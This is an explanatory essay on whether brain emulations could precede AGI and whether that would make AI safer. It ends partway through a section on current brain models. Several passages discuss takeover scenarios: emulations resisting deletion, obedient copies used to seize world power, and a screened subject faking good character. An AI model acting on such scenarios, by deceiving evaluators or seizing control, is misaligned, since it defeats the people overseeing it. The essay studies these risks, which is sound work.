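# Whether brain emulation and other human-derived intelligence could arrive before AGI, and how faster AI progress changes the time available

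## What would have to arrive before what?

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into software by modeling its wiring and internal dynamics closely enough that the model behaves as that brain does. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence want an emulation, or some other superhuman mind that began as a human one, to exist before engineers build a machine that can match human abilities in every area. Their reason, roughly, is that a copied person would start out with human values, while a machine would have to acquire them.

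Human-derived intelligence includes brain emulations, coarser software models of human brains or people, and living humans enhanced by implants or genetics. De novo AI is AI that engineers build and train without copying any brain. The proposal is about which of the two arrives first, so whether it holds up depends partly on when each would arrive. Comparing those dates requires first defining what would count as arrival.

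### Recording, mapping, modelling

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts. Recording brain activity comes first, because the standard ways of mapping a brain destroy it.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes pick up electrical signals from hundreds or thousands of cells, and fluorescent indicators let researchers follow many more under a microscope. With optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, they can switch a cell on or off and see what the rest of the circuit does. A wiring diagram alone doesn't show how often a neuron fires or how strongly it drives its neighbours, so researchers have to get those numbers from recordings. They can also test the finished model against the recordings.

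The next step is to map the brain. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them. Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry, which is one reason for the interest in expansion microscopy. In this method, technicians swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and they can also label particular molecules.

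Last, modellers turn all this into a program. They represent each neuron with a set of equations, which can describe a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or go as far as detailing the ion channels in its membrane. They tune the equations until the program reproduces the recorded activity, check it against recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal. The program also needs update rules, which specify how neurons and synapses change with experience. Without them, an emulated person could not learn or form new memories.

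This list does not include a theory of how brains produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, made it a central hypothesis that no such theory is needed. Given enough low-level data about a brain and the local rules that update its state from one moment to the next, an emulation should reproduce the brain's thinking, whether or not anyone understands it. This is a large part of the appeal for people who hope emulation could arrive before AGI, because it replaces a scientific problem with a very large engineering one.

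It is still a hypothesis that whole brain emulation is feasible. It depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail between atoms and the whole brain below which the finer details don't matter to the larger behaviour. For example, physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

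### How an emulation differs from an imitation

A chatbot trained on everything a person ever wrote might sound much like that person, but it would not be an emulation. The difference matters here because the hope about human values depends on copying what goes on inside people, not just their outward behavior.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version of the distinction. Describe the original system by its state x at time t, and by two functions:

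x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here I is the input, f carries the state forward by one step, and g turns the state into visible output. A second system, with its own state X and functions F and G, *simulates* the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs match within some tolerance. It *emulates* the original only if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the two systems work the same way inside, not because G was chosen to make them match. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no copy could track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that a copy stay within the range of what the original might have done.

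Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. More diary entries would help the model only up to a point, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

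On this definition, the large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are simulations. Schons (2025) classes them that way in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, while granting that they already surpass people at many cognitive tasks. An AI can therefore become very capable without resembling a brain.

How good a copy has to be also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom rank emulations by level of success. A "functional" emulation produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or a waking state. At the next level, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, but isn't anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one specific person. A model that produced convincing slow-wave sleep would be a major scientific achievement, but it wouldn't help with AI risk. Having trustworthy people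 in software requires an individual emulation, or at least a species generic one, that stays at that level for months and years of running.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Forecasters define this threshold differently. A stricter definition gives a later date for AGI, which makes the time available for emulation look longer even though only the definition has changed.

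Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. They would prefer a slow one, mainly because safety researchers would then know what kind of system they were dealing with and far more people would join the work.

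Differential technology development, the general strategy behind the proposal, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its advocates ask which technology should come first rather than whether a technology should exist. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on ambitious technologies, describes the emulation proposal as a "re-ordering of technology arrival". Relative speed matters because if a push for emulation brings emulation forward by five years and AGI forward by six, it sets emulation back a year relative to AGI.

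### Where the proposal came from

The 2008 roadmap, which was not a safety plan, grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford where participants set aside ethics and social consequences to concentrate on the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom gave reasons other than safety for interest in emulation: it would be a test bed for neuroscience, copyable workers could transform the economy, people might keep back-up copies of themselves, and philosophers would get an experiment on the nature of mind. The roadmap discusses AI mostly as a competing technology that might overtake emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation was easier to plan for than AI, because emulation had a well-defined goal and nobody had a clear measure of how far off AI was.

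By March 2010, people worried about AI were debating the safety argument online as an explicit proposal. Its defenders reasoned that the world already has plenty of reasonably sane minds, so copying some of them should be easier than designing a machine with good goals from scratch. Critics were already raising the main objections. Some thought emulation would arrive long after AI no matter how much anyone spent on it. Others pointed out that the neuroscience needed for emulation might give AI developers what they were missing. Still others agreed that it would be better for emulation to come first, but argued that this didn't make pushing for it the best use of additional money, which might do little to change the order.

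The idea then received little attention for years. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that the Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to emulation, held in March 2019, featuring interviews with Sandberg, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was a long way off and that AGI might come at almost any time. Interest in achieving emulation first revived when many people moved their estimates for AGI earlier, and some began to ask whether a deliberate effort could bring emulation forward too. Thirty researchers met near Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023 to discuss this, in a workshop chaired by Sandberg and the Foresight Institute's president, Allison Duettmann. According to the meeting's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy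 is viable only if AGI is not extremely close, if a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and if the speed-up brings no new risks or ethical problems of its own. The title of Sandberg's talk, "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare race, or Too Little, Too Late?", reflects the range of opinion. The effort was tiny. Participants voted on project ideas, and the three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Foresight followed up with a workshop for 60 experts in Berkeley in May 2024 and with a grants programme.

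The version of the proposal that uses AI as a helper dates from December 2023, when Bouchard (2023) published *Biological superintelligence*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post widened the idea from emulation to any superhuman intelligence based on the human brain, including uploads, brain implants, coarse-grained brain simulations and genetically engineered brains. It also includes neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's algorithms or architecture without copying any particular brain. Neuromorphic AI falls outside human-derived intelligence because it doesn't carry over any actual person's values. Bouchard thinks brain-based superintelligence would avoid the problem of aligning AI altogether if it came before AGI.

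Could AI below human level help them do so? "Probably, but how much?" was Bouchard's answer. It would depend partly on how slow and smooth the approach to AGI turned out to be. If there is a long stretch in which AI is "smarter than AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 but dumber than AGI", and if that AI speeds up science, then people could direct the extra speed at brains. (AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins; GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading language model at the time.)

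Seth Herd, who works on alignment, replied that, by general consensus, neither uploading nor good brain-computer interfaces would arrive before AGI, and wished for citations to support this. Bouchard answered with a hunch that the scaling hypothesis (roughly, that bigger models and more computing power will lead to AGI) was false, and that AGI would therefore take longer than many forum readers expected. Neither estimated when emulation would arrive, so the exchange did little to settle which would come first.

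### Two windows

People in this debate tend to conflate two hopes. The first is that human-derived intelligence will arrive before AGI. The second, more modest hope is that it will arrive after AGI but before superintelligence, in time to advise, supervise or take part in what happens next. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, rightly treats them separately, since each needs its own calculation.

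Call the period in which human-derived intelligence exists and its rival doesn't the window. Write H for the date on which the first useful human-derived intelligence exists, A for the date of AGI, and S for the date of superintelligence. Then:

Window before AGI = A − H

Window before superintelligence = S − H, where H falls after A

A negative result means there is no window before AGI. To take hypothetical dates, if AGI came in 2040 and a useful emulation in 2045, the result would be minus five years, and the only remaining question would be when superintelligence followed.

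It helps to split the window before superintelligence into two pieces:

S − H = (S − A) − (H − A)

The window is the length of the takeoff minus emulation's lag, the time emulation takes to arrive once AGI exists. If the lag is one year, a four-year takeoff leaves a window of three years, but in a three-month takeoff emulation arrives nine months after the takeoff ends. The memo's rough estimate of the lag is about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. With a lag that long, a fast takeoff, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it, leaves almost no window, while a slow takeoff could leave a useful one.

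H is a different date in each sum because it depends on who does the work. For the window before AGI, human scientists have to do it with whatever help they can get from lesser AI. For the window before superintelligence, AGI does much of it. The memo can therefore put emulation decades away in a world without AGI and still allow that it might follow AGI within several years. Someone can give up on the window before AGI without giving up on the one before superintelligence.

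The word "takeoff" is also ambiguous here. Bouchard ties the answer to a slow "takeoff to AGI", meaning the period when AI is useful to science but still below human level. If that period is long, it could widen the window before AGI, provided it brings H forward and leaves A unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's takeoff begins only once AI has reached roughly human level. A slow takeoff in their sense can't widen the window before AGI, because by then the window has closed or never opened.

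## Why would it matter if human-derived minds came first?

Developing human-derived minds before AGI, or before superintelligence, is worthwhile only if somebody could use the time in between to make later AI less dangerous. Supporters of this order think emulated people could do so.

Engineers who build AI from scratch have to give it a chosen goal and describe human values, such as fairness or happiness, in a form it can work with. Eth (2017), an applied physicist then at Yale, calls this a Herculean task in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. An emulation would avoid it, because the adult whose brain it copies already has values, including (one hopes) compassion. Eth also expects small mistakes to matter less in an emulation, since brains tolerate small disturbances. He thinks emulations would be easier to screen too, because psychologists and psychiatrists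 already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in people.

Describing human values to a machine looks less hopeless now than it did when Eth was writing in 2017, because chatbots can discuss fairness about as sensibly as most people do. But an AI can describe a value well without acting on it, and that part of his comparison still holds.

The copy has to be close, though. Eth thinks a graph of safety against similarity to the human brain would be J-shaped. A somewhat brain-like AI would be messier than an engineered one, and so harder to align with any chosen values, but it wouldn't have human compassion. He expects safety to rise above that of de novo AI only when the likeness is nearly complete. This curve, which is his judgement rather than a measurement, is also why he and others worry that brain research might produce neuromorphic AI instead of a close copy.

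A related claim is that people would understand an emulation better than a new kind of AI, because they have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 27* summarises Nick Bostrom's doubts about this from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People can know what someone is like today without knowing how that person would respond to changes meant to make them smarter. Careful engineers might also design an AI to be understandable, which nobody did for the brain.

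### What emulated people could do

A country a few years ahead of its rivals in a race to build AGI could gain far more time to think about safety if it reached brain emulation first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compares such a lead with the four years she credits to the United States on the atomic bomb. If the country had enough computers to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give it 4,000 years of thinking time for safety work. Bostrom has a more extreme example, in which emulations running at 100,000 times human speed turn a six-month lead into 50,000 years.

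These figures depend on the rivals staying behind, hardware being plentiful, and safety research being mostly thinking. If researchers need to train an AI and see how it behaves, emulated researchers have to wait for the computer, and at a thousand times human speed a one-day experiment would feel like almost three years. Salamon counts this slowness as an advantage because emulated researchers could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. It would make supervising an AI easier but delay work that depends on an AI's results.

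Copying would also make human oversight easier to scale. A developer who wants a person to check every important decision an AI makes will soon run out of people, and those people will be slow compared with the AI. With emulation, the developer could run thousands of copies of one trusted reviewer, at closer to the AI's speed. Eth adds that some alignment proposals have an AI learn human values by observing people and getting their feedback, and fast emulations could supply far more behavior to observe and far more feedback.

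A hostile AI would have less of an advantage in a world that already contained many fast emulations. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about emulations, or "ems", argues in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011) that if nobody can prove an AI safe in advance, people will have to control it as they go. He thinks this works better when the controllers are numerous and fast relative to the AI. Bostrom gives this argument only modest weight because the gap between emulations and mature AI could still be wide. He thinks it would count for more if the emulations were smarter than ordinary people as well as faster.

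Some supporters also expect emulation to reduce the demand for AI, because firms that could hire emulated workers would have less to gain from inventing artificial ones. This is probably the weakest of the benefits. An economy full of emulations would grow faster, so a smaller share of it could still mean more money for AI. Emulated people would also need rest and presumably have rights, so they would be an imperfect substitute for software that needs no rest and has no rights. Some of them would also be AI researchers. Salamon says that if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster, so she doesn't regard emulation as a stable state. Emulation could therefore make AGI arrive at an earlier date while giving the people working on safety more subjective time to think.

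If emulated people came first, they could also bring about inspections of computers that would make it harder to hide a dangerous AI project. They would have good reason to fear that someone might steal a copy of them and put it to work on a private server, so they would likely press for inspections of any computer large enough to run a person.

Most of these benefits depend on the mind being software. Humans enhanced by implants or genetics would keep human motives and might be better at alignment research, but nobody could copy them or run them at a thousand times normal speed.

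### Two dangerous transitions

If emulation arrived first, humanity would still have to deal with AI later. Bostrom expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology, because its designers are free of the constraints of a brain. Humanity would have to get through the arrival of emulation and then of AI, whereas if AI came first, there would be one dangerous transition, after which emulation would add little.

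Let a be the risk of catastrophe from AI if it arrives without emulation, b the risk from AI if emulation is already here, and p the risk from the arrival of emulation itself. A catastrophe in the first transition leaves nobody to face the second, so:

Risk with emulation first = p + (1 − p)b = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI carries a 40% risk if it arrives without emulation first, that emulation would lower this to 30%, and that the arrival of emulation carries a 10% risk of its own. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. This is only three points below 40%, because the risk from emulation offsets most of the ten-point reduction in AI risk.

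Setting the total equal to a gives the largest emulation risk at which the order still pays:

p = (a − b) / (1 − b)

With the same figures, this is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. If the arrival of emulation is more dangerous than that, going straight to AI would be safer. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous AI was to begin with. The table below uses illustrative figures again, varying the initial risk from AI while assuming that emulation always removes a quarter of it.

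| Risk from AI without emulation | Risk from AI after emulation | Emulation risk at which the order stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |

The higher someone thinks the risk from AI is, the more risk they can accept from emulation arriving first. If they put the AI risk at 80%, they can tolerate a 50% risk from the emulation transition, but at 10% they should accept emulation first only if its arrival is very safe. Bostrom reaches much the same view without numbers. He thinks emulation would probably make the later AI transition safer, but finds it very unclear whether the total risk would fall. He thinks the emulation-first path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing AI by themselves, and relatively unworried about neuromorphic AI and about many powers competing with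 none in charge.

Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but still prefers emulation first. In terms of the formula, he thinks p is small and the drop from a to b is large. He argues that the first emulations would be about as clever as people, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world, while a new AI might be far more capable than anyone from the start. Emulated researchers could then help with the second transition, and if a team of very able, very fast emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to.

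His point about billions of people is less reassuring than it sounds, because none of those people could make a million copies of themselves overnight or think for a thousand years while their opponents thought for one. A single emulation on slow hardware may be no more dangerous than the person it was copied from, but the safety case depends on having many emulations on fast hardware.

How abruptly emulation arrives matters too. Some people hope for a slower takeoff with emulations than with AI, because a brain is hard to improve. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, which is too tangled to edit safely, and Eth expects the tangle to slow an emulation's self-improvement. *Superintelligence 27* doubts this and suggests that there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. Hanson describes one way this could happen. Emulation needs scanning, models of brain cells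 and computing power, and he thinks the transition would be most disruptive if the cell models came last. Computers would already be cheap and plentiful when the first emulation worked, so its owners could run huge numbers of copies almost at once. If computing power came last, early emulations would be slow and expensive, giving everyone else some time to adjust.

Even if it would be better for emulation to come first, an effort to make that happen may fail. Bostrom points out that speeding up emulation changes the order only if the two technologies would otherwise have arrived close together, with AI slightly ahead. In the example above, having emulation first lowers the total risk by three percentage points. A research programme with a one in twenty chance of reversing the order would therefore lower the risk by 0.15 of a percentage point on average, before subtracting any harm the programme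 did.

### Would a copied person be safe?

The size of p depends largely on what emulated people would be like, and they could be worse in several ways than the people they came from.

An emulation might not preserve the original person's values. Bostrom thinks it may need to be very accurate to capture what a person cares about, and *Superintelligence 27* adds that a less accurate one could still be economically useful. A company might then run an emulated engineer who can do the job but has lost some of the original's scruples. Brains do survive a lot of small damage, as Eth says, but damage to the frontal lobes can change a person's character while leaving much of their intelligence intact, so a good score on tests of skill wouldn't show that the values had been preserved. The screening Eth has in mind would have to test character separately, and be good enough to catch a clever subject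 who faked good character to pass.

A perfect copy could still behave badly, because humans can be selfish and cruel. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict how even a person chosen for exceptional virtue would act in an alien environment, with greatly enhanced intelligence and a real opportunity to take over the world. Eth replies that people will publicly debate whom to upload a lot when the technology is new, and that more of them will want to upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. He admits that unethical people with money might get themselves uploaded anyway.

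Emulations could also alter themselves far more easily than biological humans can, and Eth acknowledges that every alteration carries some risk of value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about. He expects emulations to be careful, because few people want to become someone they would dislike, but it's less clear that they could tell which changes would do that. Salamon notes that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same with emulations and copy whichever version worked best. They could do this without understanding the brain, but then they wouldn't know what else had changed in the version they copied. She warns that once people start editing emulated brains, the results "can become inhuman fast".

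Employers might instead choose which minds to copy. Eth discusses Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy where emulations have become cheaper than human workers and do nearly all the work. Firms there copy whichever minds earn the most, and Eth concedes that this pressure would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people. Some features of this economy could help safety. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, and finds at least weak evidence that emulations would be more law-abiding and better coordinated. But he also expects fiercer competition, and Eth fears that firms under that much pressure would treat AI safeguards as dispensable.

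### Hanson and Shulman on a world of copies

Hanson and Shulman have argued about where this competition leads. Shulman's *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008) starts from Hanson's picture, in which investors keep making copies until emulations earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. An emulation that can't pay its rent faces eviction, which amounts to death if it has nowhere else to run.

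Shulman imagines millions of programmers on a Google server farm, all copied from a woman called Alice and expert in the same programming language. Then a new language replaces it, and copies of a man called Bob, trained in the new language, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them all. Shulman asks whether they would accept eviction, given that they are numerous and able to resist, and that many other emulations expect the same fate and might join them.

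Hanson, whom Shulman quotes, thinks firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be pathologically loyal to one another. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asks. He doubts that early copies would cooperate well enough to support strong cartels, and he thinks it would take time to learn how to modify human nature substantially.

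Shulman answers that if emulations resist eviction, biological humans won't keep their wealth for long. If emulations are instead so obedient that whole lineages accept deletion, whoever commands them could also use them to take over the world. Hanson's point about quarrelling twins addresses the risk that the Alices will conspire, but it is less reassuring about a ruler or company that has found a way to make them obey.

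Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, also argues that competition itself could produce this obedience. A group of copies that accept deletion can immediately replace outdated members with newly trained ones, while a group that fights every deletion falls behind. Over time this favours groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, which Shulman calls superorganisms. He warns that their greater abilities and internal coordination could increase the risk that human values are overridden. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as support for a thesis he had long disputed, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

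Neither Hanson nor Shulman could test any of this, and the safety case for emulations has a problem whichever of them is right. Salamon, whose talk drew on joint work with Shulman, lists easier coordination among emulations as one of the main reasons to want them, since it could prevent a reckless race to build AI. If Hanson is right that copies would fall out with one another, they would be less likely to seize power, but also less likely to stop such a race. If Shulman is right, emulations might well be able to stop the race, but they might be just as able to seize power.

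A group that gained control might keep it for good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) observes that computers, unlike human kings, can reprogram their servants to want to obey, which makes rebellion from within unlikely. A ruler of emulations might not even need to reprogram them. Salamon mentions that an emulation could save a copy of itself and return to it later, and that "Big Brother" could use the same trick to hold people's goals in place. If someone began to have doubts, the ruler could restore a copy saved before the doubts started.

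Hanson's 2011 post describes the transition to emulations as a time when civilization would be especially vulnerable to collapse or to a central power grab. He still wants to hurry it, because he thinks that emulations would make the world richer faster, that a richer civilization is harder to destroy, and that emulations would survive biological disasters especially well. He would hurry the modelling of brain cells most and scanning less, while slightly delaying computing power, so that the cell models don't come last. Bostrom would sooner promote scanning than brain modelling, because he thinks scanning would help neuromorphic AI less. Hanson considers it pretty unlikely that a single machine will suddenly take over the world, so he gives the arguments about AI less weight and supports emulation mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

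He also counts the emulations' own lives as a benefit, because he is confident that they would be numerous and worth living even at subsistence wages. One objection in the comments on his post was that the era of humanlike emulations he had in mind might last only a few years, and so would hardly matter compared with the trillions of years that could follow. A more immediate problem is that most of the people in Shulman's example expect to die as soon as someone trains a better worker. Anyone who stole a copy of a person could also deliberately make that person suffer, in as many instances as their computer could run, without anyone else knowing.

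Some of the mistreatment could come from the safety measures. Salamon describes repeatedly restarting the same emulation from a saved state, testing how it reacts, and then fitting it into a tightly controlled role. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when someone is watching them, and grants that moral objections might rule it out. A more accurate copy would be more likely to share the original person's values, but it would also be harder to deny that the copy was a person whose consent should be sought first. A project that treated emulations as people and sought their consent would have to give up some control over them and rely more on having chosen the right people to copy.

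## How close is neuroscience to emulating a human brain?

Nobody has yet built a convincing emulation of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with 300 neurons. How far off researchers are depends partly on what counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a fairly modest minimum. A model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish between cell types, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) also requires hormones and similar chemical signals, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, and changes in the wiring with experience. No existing model of any species has everything on his list.

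### Recording a living brain

Ideally, researchers would record every neuron in a brain at once, fast enough to catch each spike (the brief electrical pulse most neurons use to signal), for hours while the animal behaved normally. No method can do this in any species. The table shows roughly how much of each brain researchers have recorded at the level of single neurons.

| Species | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Share of the total | Samples per second |
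|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 150 | half | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80,000 | 80% | 1 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million | 1.4% | 2 |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100 on one probe | about a billionth | enough to catch spikes |

The animal recordings use calcium indicators, which make active neurons glow but respond too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Voltage indicators respond much faster, and one group used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva at over 200 samples a second, though Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the data came from a single fish.

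Schons uses a target of 200 samples a second from every neuron, or 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The mouse recording in the table produced about two million a second, so the target is 7,000 times higher for a mouse and 8.6 million times higher for a human. According to Schons, optical imaging can take about 20 samples a second from each of a million cells, which would make both gaps ten times smaller.

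Even small animals can be hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons cites this difficulty in response to critics who point out that scientists have had a worm connectome since 1986 and still can't emulate a worm. The difficulty explains why the recordings are missing, but it also means that no one has shown in any species that a wiring map and good recordings are enough for emulation.

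Larger brains are harder to record because brain tissue scatters light. Microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain is about 140 millimetres wide. The optical methods also depend on genetically modifying neurons to make a fluorescent protein, which isn't a realistic option in people at present. Most recordings of single neurons in humans therefore come from electrodes in patients who are having brain surgery or testing an implant. The figure of 100 neurons comes from operations in which the recordings lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record all the neurons of even a mouse.

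For any brain of that size or larger, modellers will have to infer how the neurons behaved from their structure after death. The plan is to learn how structure relates to behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply this to preserved human tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative and thinks it has had surprisingly little attention. One worm experiment suggests it won't be simple. Researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. To predict activity from a map of human wiring, modellers would therefore need to add a good deal of information about chemistry.

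### Mapping the wiring

Researchers have made more progress on mapping the brain's wiring than on recording its activity, in large part because they can map wiring in dead tissue, which stays still and which they can study for as long as they need.

The first worm connectome took 15 years. The team traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The savings came from automating most of the tracing, as work on flies shows. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took more than 11 hours of a person's time. A few years later, software did most of the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes per neuron correcting it. Even so, the map of about 140,000 neurons in a female fly's brain took 33 person-years of checking. A fully checked map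 of a male fly's entire central nervous system now exists too.

Several groups have imaged whole zebrafish larvae in enough detail to see synapses, but people are still checking the tracing. The most useful of these projects may be a collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google, because modellers rarely get activity and wiring from the same individual. The team recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and then scanned its brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and expected the full connectome in 2026.

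In mice, the largest reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A follow-up project aims for ten cubic millimetres in five years, using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

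Mouse neurons are also much harder to check than fly neurons. Checking one can take 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000, by Schons's estimate. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $70 billion. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and checking $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be made in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

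That projection assumes that people will soon need to do very little checking. One reason is AI tracing tools. Another is a method from E11 Bio, a non-profit, that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can recognise separated fragments as parts of the same cell. In tests, it made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But E11 Bio demonstrated it on only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and a whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger.

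For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of about 165 since 1986 and would have to fall by a further factor of nearly 10,000. A project with $100 billion could afford about a dollar per neuron. Schons scales up from the mouse to estimate that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He also estimates that the entire first human emulation, including the map, would cost tens of billions, which is hard to reconcile with $100 billion for the map alone. He acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain.

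### How long would a human scan take?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo from 2026, contains the most explicit arithmetic on scanning a human brain. The calculations are rough, and its author did many of them with extensive help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but they are still useful because the steps are easy to check.

The calculation for electron microscopy starts from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which would occupy 20 microscopes for about four years, or 80 microscope-years. Nobody has actually done this. The figure does agree with the speed of the best current machines, which image up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger:

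80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

With expansion microscopy, the best demonstration so far that was detailed enough to trace every neuron covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. One microscope running all year at that rate would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1,200,000 ÷ 1.35 = about 890,000 microscope-years

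This is slower than electron microscopy, but the team used an ordinary laboratory microscope. ExA-SPIM, another microscope, images expanded tissue 56 times as fast, which would reduce the 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Years with 1,000 microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | about 190,000 | 190 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | about 900,000 | 900 |
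| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | about 16,000 | 16 |

The last row describes a machine that doesn't exist yet. Its estimate assumes that someone can combine ExA-SPIM's speed with the roughly 20-nanometre resolution of the slower method. ExA-SPIM reached that speed at a resolution of about 250 nanometres, more than ten times too coarse to trace every neuron. Its developers are working on a new lens that, with greater tissue expansion, might bring this down to between 50 and 150 nanometres.

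If they can, the equipment would cost much less. These microscopes cost about $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed to finish in one year would cost around $4 billion, compared with something like $100 billion for the electron microscopes. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Technicians would also have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and spend about an hour and a half on each, which is a year's work for roughly 900 people.

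These numbers cover a single pass. To learn which receptors are at each synapse, technicians would have to stain the tissue with antibodies, and each pass can show only about four to six kinds of molecule. Four passes would quadruple the microscope time to 64,000 microscope-years. The raw images would total one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), depending mainly on the amount of data per voxel.

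Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't rescan it if they later discovered that a molecule they hadn't stained for was important. They would need to know which details matter before scanning a person, and the only way to find out is to build models of smaller brains and see whether they work.

### What the best models leave out

The most impressive whole-brain model so far simulates a fly tasting sugar. Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from a wiring map of about 127,400 fly neurons and published it in 2024. Its neurons are simple units that fire when their input crosses a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the map and on whether the neuron probably excites or inhibits its neighbours.

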